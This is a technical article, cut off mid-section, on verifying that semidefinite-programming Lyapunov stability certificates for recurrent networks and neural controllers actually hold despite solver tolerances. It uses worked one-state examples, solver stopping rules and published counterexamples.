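# Checking that semidefinite-programming stability certificates for neural networks are numerically sound

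## What a stability certificate claims and what it means to check it

A stability certificate for a neural network is a set of matrices that, if they satisfy a stated inequality, prove that the network's internal state decays to zero or stays bounded from every starting point. Engineers want such proofs for networks that run in a loop, such as a recurrent network, which feeds its own state back in at each step, or a neural controller, which acts on a machine and takes the machine's response as its next input. In such a loop, a small disturbance can grow with every pass. Simulation cannot rule this out, because each run tests only one of infinitely many starting points.

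Except in toy problems, people find the matrices with a semidefinite-programming solver, a numerical optimiser for problems whose unknowns are matrices. If the search succeeds, the solver reports the problem as "feasible". But it computes in floating-point arithmetic and stops once the constraints hold to within a small tolerance, so the matrices it returns may violate the inequality they are meant to satisfy. The violation is usually harmless and easy to repair, but not always. Checking a certificate means finding out which is the case, by a calculation that amounts to a proof.

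### The network and its Lyapunov function

The networks considered here have the form x⁺ = Ax + Bφ(Cx), where x is the state, a list of n numbers, and x⁺ is the state one step later. A, B and C are fixed weight matrices, and φ applies one scalar function, the activation, to each of its m inputs separately. Many architectures have this form. The textbook recurrent network, whose next state is φ(Wx) with any external input added inside φ, has A = 0, B = I and C = W. A Hopfield network, x⁺ = Wφ(x), has A = 0, B = W and C = I. A linear system controlled by a network with one hidden layer also fits, with the system's own dynamics in A. Control theorists call a linear system in feedback with a nonlinearity a Lurye system, and *Discrete-Time Stability Analysis of ReLU Feedback Systems via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) treats recurrent networks this way.

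The proof uses only the facts that the activation maps zero to zero and that its slope lies between 0 and 1. The slope condition means that when the input rises, the output does not fall and rises by no more than the input. ReLU, which is max(0, v), and tanh both meet these conditions.

Lyapunov showed that if a function V(x) is positive everywhere except at x = 0 and decreases at every step, the state must converge to zero. The usual choice is the quadratic function V(x) = xᵀPx, where P is a symmetric matrix. For V to be positive away from zero, P must be positive definite, written P ≻ 0, which means that xᵀPx > 0 for every nonzero x. *LMI Properties and Applications in Systems, Stability, and Control Theory* (Caverly and Forbes, 2026) gives the equivalent test usually used in practice, which is that a symmetric matrix is positive definite if and only if its smallest eigenvalue is above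 zero. If the smallest eigenvalue is at least zero, the matrix is positive semidefinite, written P ⪰ 0.

### Where the stability matrix comes from

Write w = φ(Cx) for the activation's output, so that x⁺ = Ax + Bw. Let ρ be a decay rate, with ρ = 1 for plain stability and smaller values for a guaranteed speed of convergence. The aim is V(x⁺) < ρ²V(x), which expands to

ρ²xᵀPx − (Ax + Bw)ᵀP(Ax + Bw) > 0.

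The left side is a quadratic expression in x and w. If w can take any value, the expression cannot be positive for all x and w, because at x = 0 it equals −wᵀBᵀPBw, which is never positive. The network never produces a nonzero w from x = 0, but the expression does not reflect this because it contains no information about φ.

The slope condition supplies it. Put v = Cx for the activation's input. Since φ(0) = 0 and the slope lies in [0, 1], each output wᵢ lies between 0 and vᵢ, so wᵢ and vᵢ − wᵢ have the same sign and wᵢ(vᵢ − wᵢ) ≥ 0. La Bella, Farina and colleagues (2024), in *Regional stability conditions for recurrent neural network-based control systems*, prove this for sigmoid activations from monotonicity and the slope bound, and the same argument covers ReLU. Multiply each of these m inequalities by a number 2λᵢ ≥ 0 of one's own choosing, add them up, and collect the λᵢ in a diagonal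 matrix Λ:

2wᵀΛ(Cx − w) ≥ 0 for every pair (x, w) that the network can produce.

Now subtract this nonnegative quantity from the decrease, and require the result to be positive for all x and w that are not both zero, including pairs the network could never produce:

ρ²xᵀPx − (Ax + Bw)ᵀP(Ax + Bw) − 2wᵀΛ(Cx − w) > 0.

If that holds, then on the pairs that do occur the decrease exceeds something nonnegative, so it is positive. Gathering the terms in xx, xw and ww gives a single symmetric matrix, the stability matrix:

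```
S(P, Λ) = |  ρ²P − AᵀPA      −AᵀPB − CᵀΛ  |
          |  −BᵀPA − ΛC       2Λ − BᵀPB   |
```

The certificate is the pair (P, Λ). It must satisfy P ≻ 0 and S(P, Λ) ≻ 0, and Λ must be diagonal with no negative entries.

Let μ be the smallest eigenvalue of S. Then V(x⁺) ≤ ρ²V(x) − μ‖x‖². If ρ = 1, summing over all time steps shows that μ times the sum of all the ‖x‖² is at most the initial value of V, which is finite, so the state tends to zero. Vahedi Noori and colleagues argue similarly for an inequality that also involves several past steps. If ρ < 1, the size of the state, measured by √V, falls to at most ρ times its previous value at each step.

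The same matrix also proves a stronger property, contraction, which means that any two trajectories under the same input approach each other at rate ρ. The slope condition holds for the difference between any two inputs as well as for a single input, so x can represent the difference between two trajectories. *Contracting Neural Networks* (Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues, 2026) derives the matrix this way, with the opposite sign throughout, and concludes that the network is contracting. It requires only S ⪰ 0, because ρ < 1 already makes the contraction strict. The strict version, S ≻ 0, is more useful for checking, because when the smallest eigenvalue is exactly zero, the slightest error can make it negative.

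The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the network may be stable even if a solver finds no certificate. Setting w = 0 in the inequality shows that P must also prove stability for the linear system x⁺ = Ax, and setting w = Cx shows the same for x⁺ = (A + BC)x. These are the two extreme activations: one always outputs zero and the other returns its input unchanged. La Bella and colleagues prove the corresponding restriction for their version of the inequality. They consider the global condition often too conservative for practical use, so they also certify stability within an ellipsoid only.

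### A linear matrix inequality, and the program that solves it

P and Λ enter S only linearly, because S contains products of P with the weights but none of P with itself or with Λ. The requirement that a symmetric matrix depending linearly on the unknowns be positive definite or semidefinite is a linear matrix inequality (LMI), and minimising a linear function subject to LMIs is a semidefinite program (SDP). The solutions of an LMI form a convex set, so a solver cannot get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global, as it might when training a network. Caverly and Forbes list more than a dozen solvers, including SeDuMi, SDPT3 and Mosek, and the modelling tools that translate a matrix formula into the format a solver accepts. For a network with 50 states and 50 activations, S is a 100 × 100 matrix and there are 1,325 unknowns, of which 1,275 are independent entries of P and 50 are entries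 of Λ.

It helps to have a case small enough to check on paper. Take the network with one state, x⁺ = 0.5x + b·ReLU(x), and set b = 0.4. There is no mystery about its stability: a positive state shrinks to 0.9 of itself at each step and a negative one to half. That makes it a good test of the machinery. Here A = 0.5, B = 0.4 and C = 1, while P and Λ are single numbers p and λ. With ρ = 1,

```
S(p, λ) = p · |  0.75  −0.20 |  +  λ · |  0  −1 |
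              | −0.20  −0.16 |         | −1   2 |
```

With λ = 0 the lower right entry is negative, and no choice of p > 0 can rescue it. With p = 1 and λ = 0.55 the sum is

```
S = |  0.75  −0.75 |
    | −0.75   0.94 |
```

A symmetric 2 × 2 matrix is positive definite when its upper left entry and its determinant are both positive. For S, the entry is 0.75 and the determinant is 0.75 × 0.94 − 0.75² = 0.705 − 0.5625 = 0.1425, so the certificate holds. The eigenvalues are about 0.089 and 1.601. The margin is the smallest eigenvalue of S at the numbers under test, here about 0.089.

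Substituting actual states illustrates the proof. For x = 1 the activation gives w = 1, and the quadratic expression equals 0.75 − 1.5 + 0.94 = 0.19, which is the true drop in V, 1 − 0.9². For x = −1 the activation gives w = 0, and the expression equals 0.75, which is 1 − 0.5². At p = 1, λ = 0.55 makes the determinant largest. For a general rate ρ, the determinant is largest at λ = ρ² − 0.45, where it equals (ρ² − 0.25)(ρ² − 0.81), which is positive for every ρ between 0.9 and 1. So the LMI recovers the true decay rate of this network, which it rarely does for larger networks.

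A margin of 0.089 means that S stays positive definite under any symmetric disturbance whose eigenvalues are all below 0.089 in absolute value. The margin means little without the scale of P and Λ, because multiplying both by ten raises it to 0.89 without improving the certificate.

The numbers a solver returns are a candidate. They become a validated certificate once someone proves that they satisfy the inequalities, using exact arithmetic or arithmetic with a rigorous error bound. The pair (1, 0.55) is already validated, because the calculation above used short decimals and no rounding. If the eigenvalues of a 100 × 100 S, computed in ordinary floating point, are all positive, that is good evidence but not validation, because both the entries of S and the computed eigenvalues have rounding errors.

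### Three claims that travel under one word

A paper that reports its stability LMI as "feasible" may leave a reader believing any of these:

1. The returned matrices satisfy the inequality exactly.
2. Some matrices near the returned ones satisfy it.
3. The network is stable as a computer executes it.

The one-state network shows how a certificate can be false even though the network is stable. At p = 1 the inequality holds for λ between about 0.172508 and 0.927492. Suppose a user asks for the smallest workable λ and a paper reports it to four decimals as 0.1725. At that value the determinant is −0.00000625, so S is not positive definite and the printed certificate is false. Increasing λ by 0.0001 to 0.1726 makes the determinant positive and the certificate valid.

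To show that the mathematical model is stable, it is enough that some matrices near the computed ones satisfy the inequality, because the theorem needs only that some P and Λ exist. The computed P must satisfy the inequality itself if it is then used to bound the state. *Numerical Computations and Proofs* (Roux, 2025) uses the ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ 1 to bound the variables of programs similar to those used in flight control. La Bella and colleagues use the same kind of ellipsoid to estimate the starting points from which a network settles. If P fails its inequality, the state may leave the ellipsoid, even if it would have stayed inside a slightly different one.

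Stability of the program as executed is a claim about a different system, because the machine rounds every product and sum and so computes only something close to 0.5x + 0.4·ReLU(x). Roux calls the solver's errors and the running program's errors "two fundamentally different issues", and even a correct proof of the LMI deals only with the solver's errors.

A published "feasible" status normally supports only one of the three claims, that valid matrices exist near the returned ones, and it is evidence for that claim, not proof. The status means that the solver's own floating-point measures of error fell below its tolerance. When the margin is large relative to that error, valid matrices almost certainly exist, and the returned ones are very likely valid themselves. When the margin is about the same size as the error, the status provides almost no information. In an example from program analysis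 given by Roux, the solver SDPT3 returned a loop invariant, a region that a program's variables should never leave. All the standard error measures were below 10⁻⁸, yet runs of the program left the region.

Small numerical errors matter more when an SDP is minimised, because the minimum normally lies on the edge of the set of solutions, where the margin is zero. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (Hamelbeck and Schiffer, 2025) computes what it calls a certified upper bound on how strongly a recurrent network amplifies changes in its inputs and initial state, by minimising the bound under an LMI. On short sequences the bound is roughly 1% above the largest amplification found by testing. The paper's theorem guarantees the bound if the LMI holds, but the bound is certified only once someone has checked that the LMI holds for the multipliers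 the solver returned. A 1% gap is far larger than an error of 10⁻⁸, so the bound is probably sound after a little rounding up, but people generally take "certified" to mean more than probably sound.

### Inequality form and equality form

How hard the check is depends on the form of the problem. The stability LMI is in inequality form, so for any symmetric P and diagonal Λ one can compute S and test it. The test doesn't depend on how the solver produced the values, so it is still valid if the solver stopped early or a bug corrupted a digit. One can also round the values before testing them. In the one-state network, replacing λ = 0.55 by 0.5 leaves a determinant of 0.14, and the new pair is as good a proof as the old. The only equality constraints are that P be symmetric and Λ diagonal, and one can enforce them by copying the upper half of P onto the lower and setting the off-diagonal entries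 of Λ to zero.

In equality form the unknown matrix must be positive semidefinite and must also satisfy equations exactly. Sum-of-squares programs, which prove that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares, usually arrive in this form. They matter here because a polynomial Lyapunov function can succeed where a quadratic one fails. Roux works through the polynomial

f = 2x₁⁴ + 2x₁³x₂ − x₁²x₂² + 5x₂⁴.

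Let z = (x₁², x₂², x₁x₂). If f = zᵀQz for some symmetric matrix Q ⪰ 0, then f is a sum of squares. Matching coefficients gives five equations: q₁₁ = 2, q₂₂ = 5, q₁₃ = 1, q₂₃ = 0 and q₃₃ + 2q₁₂ = −1. Setting q₁₂ = −2 and q₃₃ = 3 satisfies the last equation, and the resulting Q is positive definite, with determinant 13.

If the solver returns 3.00000001 for q₃₃, Q is still positive definite by a wide margin, but zᵀQz equals f + 10⁻⁸x₁²x₂², so Q proves that this other polynomial is nonnegative. Checking the eigenvalues of Q would be enough in inequality form, but here it doesn't prove anything about f. Solvers that work this way approach the equations step by step and stop short of them, so the returned Q practically never satisfies them exactly. A proof must therefore establish the claim about nearby matrices, that some small correction E exists for which Q + E satisfies every equation and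 is still positive semidefinite. Here Q is far enough from singular to allow this correction. A matrix near Roux's own solution, q₁₂ = −3 and q₃₃ = 5, would leave no such margin, because Roux's matrix has a zero eigenvalue, which a small correction could make positive or negative.

The two forms are closer than they look. Caverly and Forbes set out the standard pairing in which every SDP in inequality form has a dual, a companion problem in equality form. One can also convert a sum-of-squares program directly, by solving the equations before the solver ever sees them. In Roux's example the five equations leave one number free, t = q₁₂, and every admissible matrix is

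```
Q(t) = |  2    t      1    |
       |  t    5      0    |
       |  1    0   −1 − 2t |
```

Any t satisfies the equations, so only the LMI Q(t) ⪰ 0 remains. YALMIP, a widely used modelling tool for Matlab, offers both the kernel representation (equations) and the image representation (free parameters). YALMIP's *Strictly feasible sum-of-squares solutions* warns that the solver's final solution is very often slightly infeasible. It also gives the kernel representation as the default, so users who don't change the settings get the form that is harder to check.

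## What the solver returns and how it can mislead

The solver also turns an inequality into an equation. To impose S(P, Λ) ⪰ 0, it adds an unknown matrix Z, called the slack, and looks for P, Λ and Z with S(P, Λ) = Z and Z ⪰ 0. It keeps Z positive definite throughout while reducing the difference between S(P, Λ) and Z. Once that difference is below the tolerance, the solver stops, reports success and returns P and Λ, without needing to check that S(P, Λ) itself is positive definite.

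### One step of an interior-point method

Most solvers that engineers use for stability LMIs, including MOSEK, SDPT3 and SeDuMi, are interior-point methods. They approach the solution from inside the region where the matrices are positive definite. The barrier term −log det Z keeps them there because it grows without limit as the smallest eigenvalue of Z falls to zero. The solver adds this term to the objective with a weight β > 0, solves the new problem approximately, reduces β and repeats.

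The one-state network with b = 0.4 and p = 1 shows the effect. Suppose the user wants the smallest λ that works. With the barrier, the problem is to minimise λ − β log det S(1, λ), where det S(1, λ) = −λ² + 1.1λ − 0.16. Setting the derivative to zero gives

λ(β) = 0.55 + β − √(0.1425 + β²).

λ(β) is 0.481 for β = 1, 0.259 for β = 0.1 and 0.182 for β = 0.01. As β decreases, λ(β) traces the central path from near 0.55, where the determinant is largest, to 0.1725, on the edge of the solution set. Close to the end the margin is about 0.8β, so a solver that stops at β = 10⁻⁸ returns a λ with a margin of about 8·10⁻⁹. If the user only wants some valid pair and sets no objective, the path doesn't lead to the edge, and the solver tends to stop nearer the middle.

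For a general network, list the unknown entries of P and Λ as y₁, y₂ and so on. Let Sᵢ be the matrix that multiplies yᵢ in S, and cᵢ the coefficient of yᵢ in the objective. A point on the central path satisfies three conditions:

```
S(y) = Z
⟨Sᵢ, X⟩ = cᵢ    for every i
XZ = βI
```

Here ⟨Sᵢ, X⟩ is the sum of the products of corresponding entries. The matrix X is a positive definite multiplier that appears because the derivative of the barrier involves βZ⁻¹. Methods that update X and Z together are called primal-dual. When the first two lines hold, the duality gap ⟨X, Z⟩ bounds the distance between the current objective and the true minimum. The gap shrinks in proportion to β.

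The solver's current y, X and Z do not satisfy these conditions, so it looks for changes Δy, ΔX and ΔZ that would correct this. Only the last condition is nonlinear, and Newton's method makes it linear by dropping the product ΔXΔZ. The solver computes the changes from the resulting linear equations, then applies a fraction α of them, with α small enough that X and Z stay positive definite.

Call R = S(y) − Z the residual. Because the first condition is linear, a full step would remove R, and a step of length α leaves (1 − α)R. The starting point can therefore be crude. SDPA, another interior-point solver, starts from a multiple of the identity matrix, as Lasserre and Magron (2018), in *In SDP Relaxations, Inaccurate Solvers Do Robust Optimization*, explain. Suppose the solver starts the one-state problem at λ = 1 and Z = I. Then

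```
S(1, 1) = |  0.75  −1.20 |        R = | −0.25  −1.20 |
          | −1.20   1.84 |            | −1.20   0.84 |
```

S has determinant −0.06, so it is not positive definite, although Z is. If every step has α = 0.9, nine steps reduce the largest entry of R from 1.2 to 1.2·10⁻⁹. The solver chooses α to keep Z positive definite at every step.

MOSEK adds a scale factor to the unknowns so that one calculation can end in either a solution or a proof that none exists. According to MOSEK's *Conic Optimization*, the residuals and the duality gap then go to zero at the same rate. The sample log there shows this, with the residual and β columns both going from 1.0 to 0.27, 0.065, 0.0017 and 1.4·10⁻⁸ over five lines. So if MOSEK stops early, the returned point is very unlikely to satisfy its equations.

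### The stopping rule

MOSEK accepts the equation S(y) = Z when the largest entry of the residual is at most ε(1 + ‖c‖), where ε is the tolerance and ‖c‖ is the largest constant in the constraints. It applies similar rules to the equations for X and to the duality gap. MOSEK's *Parameters (alphabetical list sorted by type)* gives 10⁻⁸ as the default tolerance for the gap. Other interior-point solvers, such as SDPT3 and Clarabel, normally use similar tolerances.

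The factor 1 + ‖c‖ makes the tolerance relative, which Erling Andersen of MOSEK had to point out to a user in Nguyễn (2024), *Which numerical value is consider as zero is mosek*. In the stability LMI all the constants are zero, so the permitted residual is ε. If a user adds P ⪯ 10⁶·I to stop the entries of P from growing, the largest constant becomes a million. With ε = 10⁻⁸, the rule then permits an error of 0.01 in every equation, including those that define S, so a margin of 0.005 would be meaningless.

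What the user holds at the end is

S(P, Λ) = Z + R.

The smallest eigenvalue of S is at least that of Z minus the size of R, meaning R's largest absolute eigenvalue. If R has size 10⁻⁸, S is positive definite when the smallest eigenvalue of Z is 10⁻³, but may well have a negative eigenvalue when it is 10⁻¹⁰, even though the solver met all its criteria. MOSEK's rule limits the entries of R, but an N × N matrix whose entries are at most r in absolute value can have size Nr. For the 100 × 100 matrix of the last section, a permitted error of 10⁻⁸ per entry can lower the smallest eigenvalue by 10⁻⁶.

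### Error measures and status messages

Solvers and benchmark tables often report six numbers known as the DIMACS errors, after the research centre that organised a comparison of SDP solvers around the year 2000. In the notation used here they are:

| Error | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 1 | how far X misses the equations ⟨Sᵢ, X⟩ = cᵢ |
| 2 | the most negative eigenvalue of X, or zero if it has none |
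| 3 | the size of the residual S(P, Λ) − Z |
| 4 | the most negative eigenvalue of Z, or zero if it has none |
| 5 | the difference between the two objective values, which should be equal |
| 6 | the product ⟨X, Z⟩ |

The definition divides each number by one plus the size of the relevant data. For a stability certificate, errors 3 and 4 matter, and neither of them is the smallest eigenvalue of S. Error 4 is zero for any interior-point solver, since Z never leaves the positive definite region. Error 3 can be tiny and still exceed the smallest eigenvalue of Z. A table of DIMACS errors therefore doesn't show whether the certificate holds. (If the modelling tool poses the problem in equality form, errors 1 and 2 play this role.)

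The solver summarizes these numbers in a status message. MOSEK reports separately on whether the run finished and how good the solution is, and its *Accessing the solution* tells users to check both. A run without errors means only that the program ended normally. The solution status "optimal" means that the residuals and the gap met either their original tolerances or looser ones. If MOSEK stalls before meeting the original tolerances, it multiplies them all by a factor, 1000 by default, and still reports "optimal" if the current point passes. A gap tolerance of 10⁻⁸ can thus become 10⁻⁵.

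Araújo (2022), in *mosek incorrectly declares solution as optimal*, ran into this with an SDP from quantum information whose true optimum is provably zero. A published paper had reported 0.00094. In one formulation, MOSEK returned 0.000049 with the status "optimal", although a column in the log that should approach 1 when a solution exists stood at 0.53. In the companion formulation, MOSEK returned 0.00093 with the status "unknown". When Araújo lowered the factor from 1000 to 1, the status of the first formulation also became "unknown". The problem has no strictly feasible point, which makes it unusually hard for solvers. Andersen replied that this caused the behaviour, which he did not regard as a bug. He may be right, but the user still cannot tell from the status which tolerance applied. Anyone who wants to rely on a certificate should set the factor to 1.

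Modelling tools can also set the solver's tolerances and report a status of their own. CVX, a modelling tool for Matlab, reports "Solved" when the solver reaches the stricter of two precision levels and "Solved/Inaccurate" when it reaches only the looser one. CVX also sets MOSEK's tolerances, to about 1.5·10⁻⁸ by default, according to a MOSEK developer in *setting mosek precision* (2019). Asking for more precision can make the solver fail. RoyiAvital (2020) reported failures at CVX's "best" setting in *Mosek Solver Fails in High Accuracy Mode*, and a MOSEK developer traced them to CVX setting the tolerances to zero. To know the tolerance behind a paper's results, a reader therefore needs to know the modelling tool and its settings as well as the solver.

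### First-order solvers

Interior-point methods solve a large linear system at every step, which takes too much computation for big networks. First-order solvers such as SCS, the Splitting Conic Solver, need much less computation per step. SCS alternates between solving a linear system and projecting a matrix onto the set of positive semidefinite matrices. The linear system always has the same matrix, so SCS can reuse one factorisation for many steps. For the projection, it computes the eigenvalues of the matrix being projected and sets the negative ones to zero.

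First-order methods such as SCS need many steps for each extra digit of accuracy, so they usually stop at a much looser tolerance, normally around 10⁻⁴ for SCS. The projection also removes the margin by which an interior-point method keeps Z positive definite. Whenever the projection has clipped a negative eigenvalue, Z has an eigenvalue of exactly zero. If v is the corresponding eigenvector, then Zv = 0 and vᵀSv = vᵀRv, which is as likely to be negative as positive. A returned S that is not positive definite is therefore an ordinary outcome with SCS, whereas with an interior-point solver it is a sign of trouble.

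Sometimes the solver returns the wrong status. In Hopkins's *SCS and Mosek give very different answers*, SCS 3.2.4 reported a point as optimal even though its residual was very large and variables required to lie between 0 and 1 fell outside that range. The reply called this a likely bug and added that users should be very suspicious of any SDP that MOSEK struggles to solve.

### Two unstable networks that pass

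A network with a nearly valid certificate is not always nearly stable, so the errors described so far may not be harmless. The one-state network illustrates when it is nearly stable and when it isn't.

For any weight b, the four entries of S add up to

0.75p − 2(0.5bp + λ) + (2λ − b²p) = p(1 − (0.5 + b)²).

The λ terms cancel in the sum of the entries. This sum equals eᵀSe for the vector e = (1, 1), so it must be positive if S is positive definite. Therefore, when 0.5 + b > 1, no choice of p > 0 and λ can satisfy the LMI. The LMI should be infeasible in this case, because a positive state grows by the factor 0.5 + b at each step. Since e has squared length 2, the smallest eigenvalue of S is at most half the sum.

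Take b = 0.5 + 10⁻⁹, p = 1 and λ = 0.5. Then

```
S = |  0.75           −0.7500000005 |
    | −0.7500000005    0.749999999  |
```

The smallest eigenvalue of S is about −10⁻⁹. Setting Z = S + 2·10⁻⁹·I gives a positive definite slack with smallest eigenvalue about 10⁻⁹ and a residual of size 2·10⁻⁹. A solver with a tolerance of 10⁻⁸ can accept this candidate, although the network is unstable and no certificate exists. The instability is slow, since a positive state takes about 690 million steps to double, or eighty days at a hundred steps a second. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the same thing can happen at b = 0.5001, where the state doubles in about seventy seconds.

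With b = 0.6 the instability is not slow at all. A positive state grows by 10% at each step and is more than a hundred times larger after fifty. Take p = 10⁻⁸ and λ = p/2. Then

```
S = 10⁻⁸ · |  0.75  −0.80 |
           | −0.80   0.64 |
```

and its smallest eigenvalue is about −1.1·10⁻⁹. The violation is hardly bigger than before, and a tolerance of 10⁻⁸ lets it through. It is small only because p is small. Relative to p it is 11%, and by choosing p small enough one can get any unstable network past any fixed tolerance.

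Numbers like these arise in ordinary use. If the only constraints are P ⪰ 0 and S(P, Λ) ⪰ 0, then P = 0 and Λ = 0 is always a solution, and for b = 0.6 it is the only one. An interior-point solver converges toward it while keeping p positive, and typically stops with p and λ at about the size of the tolerance. The user sees "optimal" and confirms that p is positive. Fixing the scale, for instance by requiring P ⪰ I, prevents this, because the violation is then at least 0.105, which is larger than any reasonable tolerance.

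In both cases, the eigenvalue test from the last section detects the error. Double-precision arithmetic has a relative error of about 10⁻¹⁶, so an eigenvalue of −10⁻⁹ next to one of 1.5 is easy to distinguish from rounding error. The test takes almost no time compared with solving the SDP.

### Why exact arithmetic inside the solver would not help

Neither of these false acceptances involves floating-point rounding. The matrices above violate the inequality by amounts that one can work out by hand, and a solver that computed with exact fractions and stopped at a tolerance of 10⁻⁸ would accept them too. Roux makes this point about SDP solvers in general. He thinks the approximate nature of the interior-point algorithm probably matters more than rounding, and that a solver in exact rational arithmetic, if one could build it, would be dramatically slower and still wouldn't give sound results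 straight away.

The solutions of a linear program form a region with flat sides and finitely many corners, one of which is optimal. The simplex method moves from corner to corner and reaches the optimum exactly after finitely many steps. The solution set of an LMI has curved sides, so there is no finite list of points to search, and an interior-point method approaches the optimum without reaching it. The optimum may also be irrational. In the one-state network with b = 0.4 and p = 1, the smallest λ is (11 − √57)/20, which a solver using rational arithmetic cannot represent exactly.

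In exact arithmetic, a full Newton step removes the residual of the linear equations, so a solver that took one would satisfy S(y) = Z from then on. But many steps are shorter, and in MOSEK's variant the residual vanishes only in the limit. The fractions in exact arithmetic would also get longer with every linear system solved.

*A Reflexive Tactic for Polynomial Positivity using Numerical Solvers and Floating-Point Computations* (Roux, 2022) lists four reasons why SDP solutions are approximate: inexact termination, lack of strict feasibility, ill conditioning and rounding. Computing with more digits helps with the last two. It also allows a smaller tolerance, which would expose a network with b = 0.5 + 10⁻⁹, but not one with b = 0.5 + 10⁻⁴⁰.

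### Two false loop invariants

The SDPT3 example from the last section passed on every DIMACS error, yet one can verify by hand how badly it fails. The program starts with (x₁, x₂) anywhere in the disc of radius 1.5 around the origin and repeats two assignments for ever: x₁ becomes x₁x₂, and then x₂ becomes minus the new x₁. The task is to find a polynomial p such that the region p ≥ 0 contains the disc and the program never leaves it. SDPT3 returned

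p = 1 + 2.46x₁² + 2.46x₂² − 5·10⁻⁷x₁⁴ − 2.46x₁²x₂² − 5·10⁻⁷x₂⁴.

Starting from x₁ = x₂ = 1.06, which lies inside the disc, the program reaches (1.124, −1.124) after one pass, (−1.262, 1.262) after two, and (−1.594, 1.594) after three. At the third point p is about −2.4, so the program has left the region p ≥ 0. From the first pass on, both variables square in size at each pass, and because their sizes are above 1, they grow without limit. The region is bounded because the fourth-degree terms of p are all negative, so the program never returns to it. No bounded region that contains the disc can therefore be an invariant, which means the solver's answer was not a slightly inaccurate version of a correct one. The two coefficients of 5·10⁻⁷ are also suspect because they are tiny next to the others, yet they alone bound the region along the axes.

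Roux's other example is a sixth-degree polynomial that Adjé, Garoche and Magron had found with numerical solvers and published as an invariant for a program with two variables and a branch. Roux found points in the region that a single pass of the loop takes outside it, so the polynomial doesn't prove what it was meant to. However, this program does have an invariant of the kind they were looking for, and Roux found one of degree eight and proved it correct. Nobody could have told from the solver's report alone which of the two failures could be fixed. *Validating numerical semidefinite programming solvers for polynomial invariants* (Roux, Voronin and Sankaranarayanan, 2018) analyses the sources of such errors in more detail.

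### The solver as the solver of a nearby problem

Lasserre and Magron offer a more forgiving explanation. A solver with tolerance ε treats an equation as satisfied when its two sides differ by at most ε, and a matrix as positive semidefinite when its eigenvalues are above some small negative number −η. If the computation is otherwise exact, the solver is correctly solving a slightly different problem. Lasserre and Magron prove that, under mild conditions, its answer is the best one available among all problems whose data lie within ε of the original. People solve this kind of problem on purpose in optimisation under uncertainty.

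Their main example is a variant of Motzkin's polynomial,

f = 1/27 + x₁²x₂²(x₁² + x₂² − 1).

The polynomial f has a minimum of zero, which it reaches at four points. One way to bound f from below is to find the largest number ℓ such that f − ℓ is a sum of squares. No such ℓ exists for this f, so the solver should report that there is no bound. Lasserre and Magron ran SDPA on this problem in double precision with a tolerance of 10⁻⁷, allowing squares up to degree 16. SDPA returned a bound of −0.00018, close to the true minimum, and they could read off all four minimising points from its output. When they repeated the calculation with many more digits and a tolerance of 10⁻³⁰, the bound fell to −18.3 and they could no longer recover the four points.

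The low-precision result was correct for a slightly different polynomial, since the sum of squares that SDPA found differed from f by terms with coefficients below 10⁻⁸. Lasserre and Magron deliberately added such terms to f, with coefficient 10⁻⁸, solved the new problem at a tolerance of 10⁻³⁰, and recovered the four points. The wrong answer looked convincing because any nonnegative polynomial becomes a sum of squares when arbitrarily small terms like these are added, if their degree is high enough.

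A tiny change in the data can also have a large effect. Lasserre and Magron minimised f(x) = (x − 100)²((x − 1)² + 0.001/99²), which is 0 at x = 100 and 0.001 at x = 1. At a tolerance of 10⁻⁷ the solver returned x = 0.9999, near the wrong minimum, and at 10⁻³⁰ it returned x = 99.16. Adding 10⁻⁷x⁴ to f makes a negligible difference at x = 1, but at x = 100 it adds 10, ten thousand times the difference between the two minima.

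Lasserre and Magron know of no solver that lets the user set η, so their experiments vary only the tolerance on the equations. They regard low precision as useful for getting hints about a solution, which is different from proving one.

For stability certificates, their account means that the solver has established S(P, Λ) + E ⪰ 0 for some matrix E with entries of size at most ε. This inequality may or may not be the stability condition for a nearby network. For b = 0.5 + 10⁻⁹ and p = 1, it is. Lowering b by 10⁻⁹ to 0.5 gives an S with smallest eigenvalue exactly zero, and the state of that network stays bounded, though it need not decay. An engineer might reasonably accept this, since storing b in single precision can change its value by thirty times as much. For b = 0.6 and p = 10⁻⁸, E is just as small, but the nearest network that satisfies the inequality still has b = 0.5, a sixth less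 than the actual weight. Changing b changes S in proportion to p, so when p is tiny, a tiny E can correspond to a large change in the network. The solver's error is therefore reassuring only when it is small compared with P.

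## Posing the problem so that the answer can be checked

The effect of a solver's error is proportional to the size of P, which the user can control before solving. The user also chooses the units of the problem, the strictness of the inequality and the quantity to optimise. These choices largely determine whether the candidate lies well inside the solution set or on its edge, where no check can succeed.

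### Fixing the scale of P

S is linear in P and Λ, so multiplying both by a positive number multiplies S by the same number. Dividing both matrices in any valid pair by the smallest eigenvalue of P therefore gives a valid pair with P ⪰ I, so requiring P ⪰ I does not exclude any network that has a valid pair. The constraint removes only the solution P = 0, Λ = 0 and the tiny candidates around it, which let the unstable network with b = 0.6 pass.

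P can still be very large in some directions. Adding P ⪯ κI keeps its condition number, the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest, at or below κ. Since V(x) lies between ‖x‖² and κ‖x‖², the certificate shows that after k steps the state is at most √κ·ρᵏ times its initial size. With κ = 10⁶, this bound allows the state to grow up to a thousandfold before it decays. Roux met a similar problem when he computed ellipsoids to bound the variables of control programs. An arbitrary solution of the Lyapunov inequality can give very pessimistic bounds, so he looked for the ellipsoid that fits inside the smallest sphere.

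A large κ also loosens MOSEK's relative stopping rule. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, κ = 100 permits an error of about 10⁻⁶ in each entry of S. Dividing the constraints by κ gives (1/κ)I ⪯ P ⪯ I, whose largest constant is 1, so the permitted error is 2·10⁻⁸ for any κ. A moderate κ is still best, because a very large one shrinks the lower limit 1/κ to the size of the solver's error, and P may then fail to be positive definite.

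An upper limit on P usually limits Λ as well. Let cᵢ be the row of C that holds the input weights of neuron i. Take x to be the unit vector along cᵢ, set wᵢ to half the neuron's input, and set every other output to zero. Substituting these into S ⪰ 0 gives

λᵢ ≤ 2ρ²κ / ‖cᵢ‖².

A very large multiplier can therefore appear only at a neuron with very small input weights. If the weights are all zero, the neuron's output is always zero, so the user can delete it.

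### Rescaling states and neurons

Some problems need a large κ only because of their units. If I ⪯ P ⪯ κI and P decreases along x⁺ = Ax, then ‖Ax‖² < κ‖x‖² for every nonzero x, so κ must exceed the square of the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector. Consider the linear system

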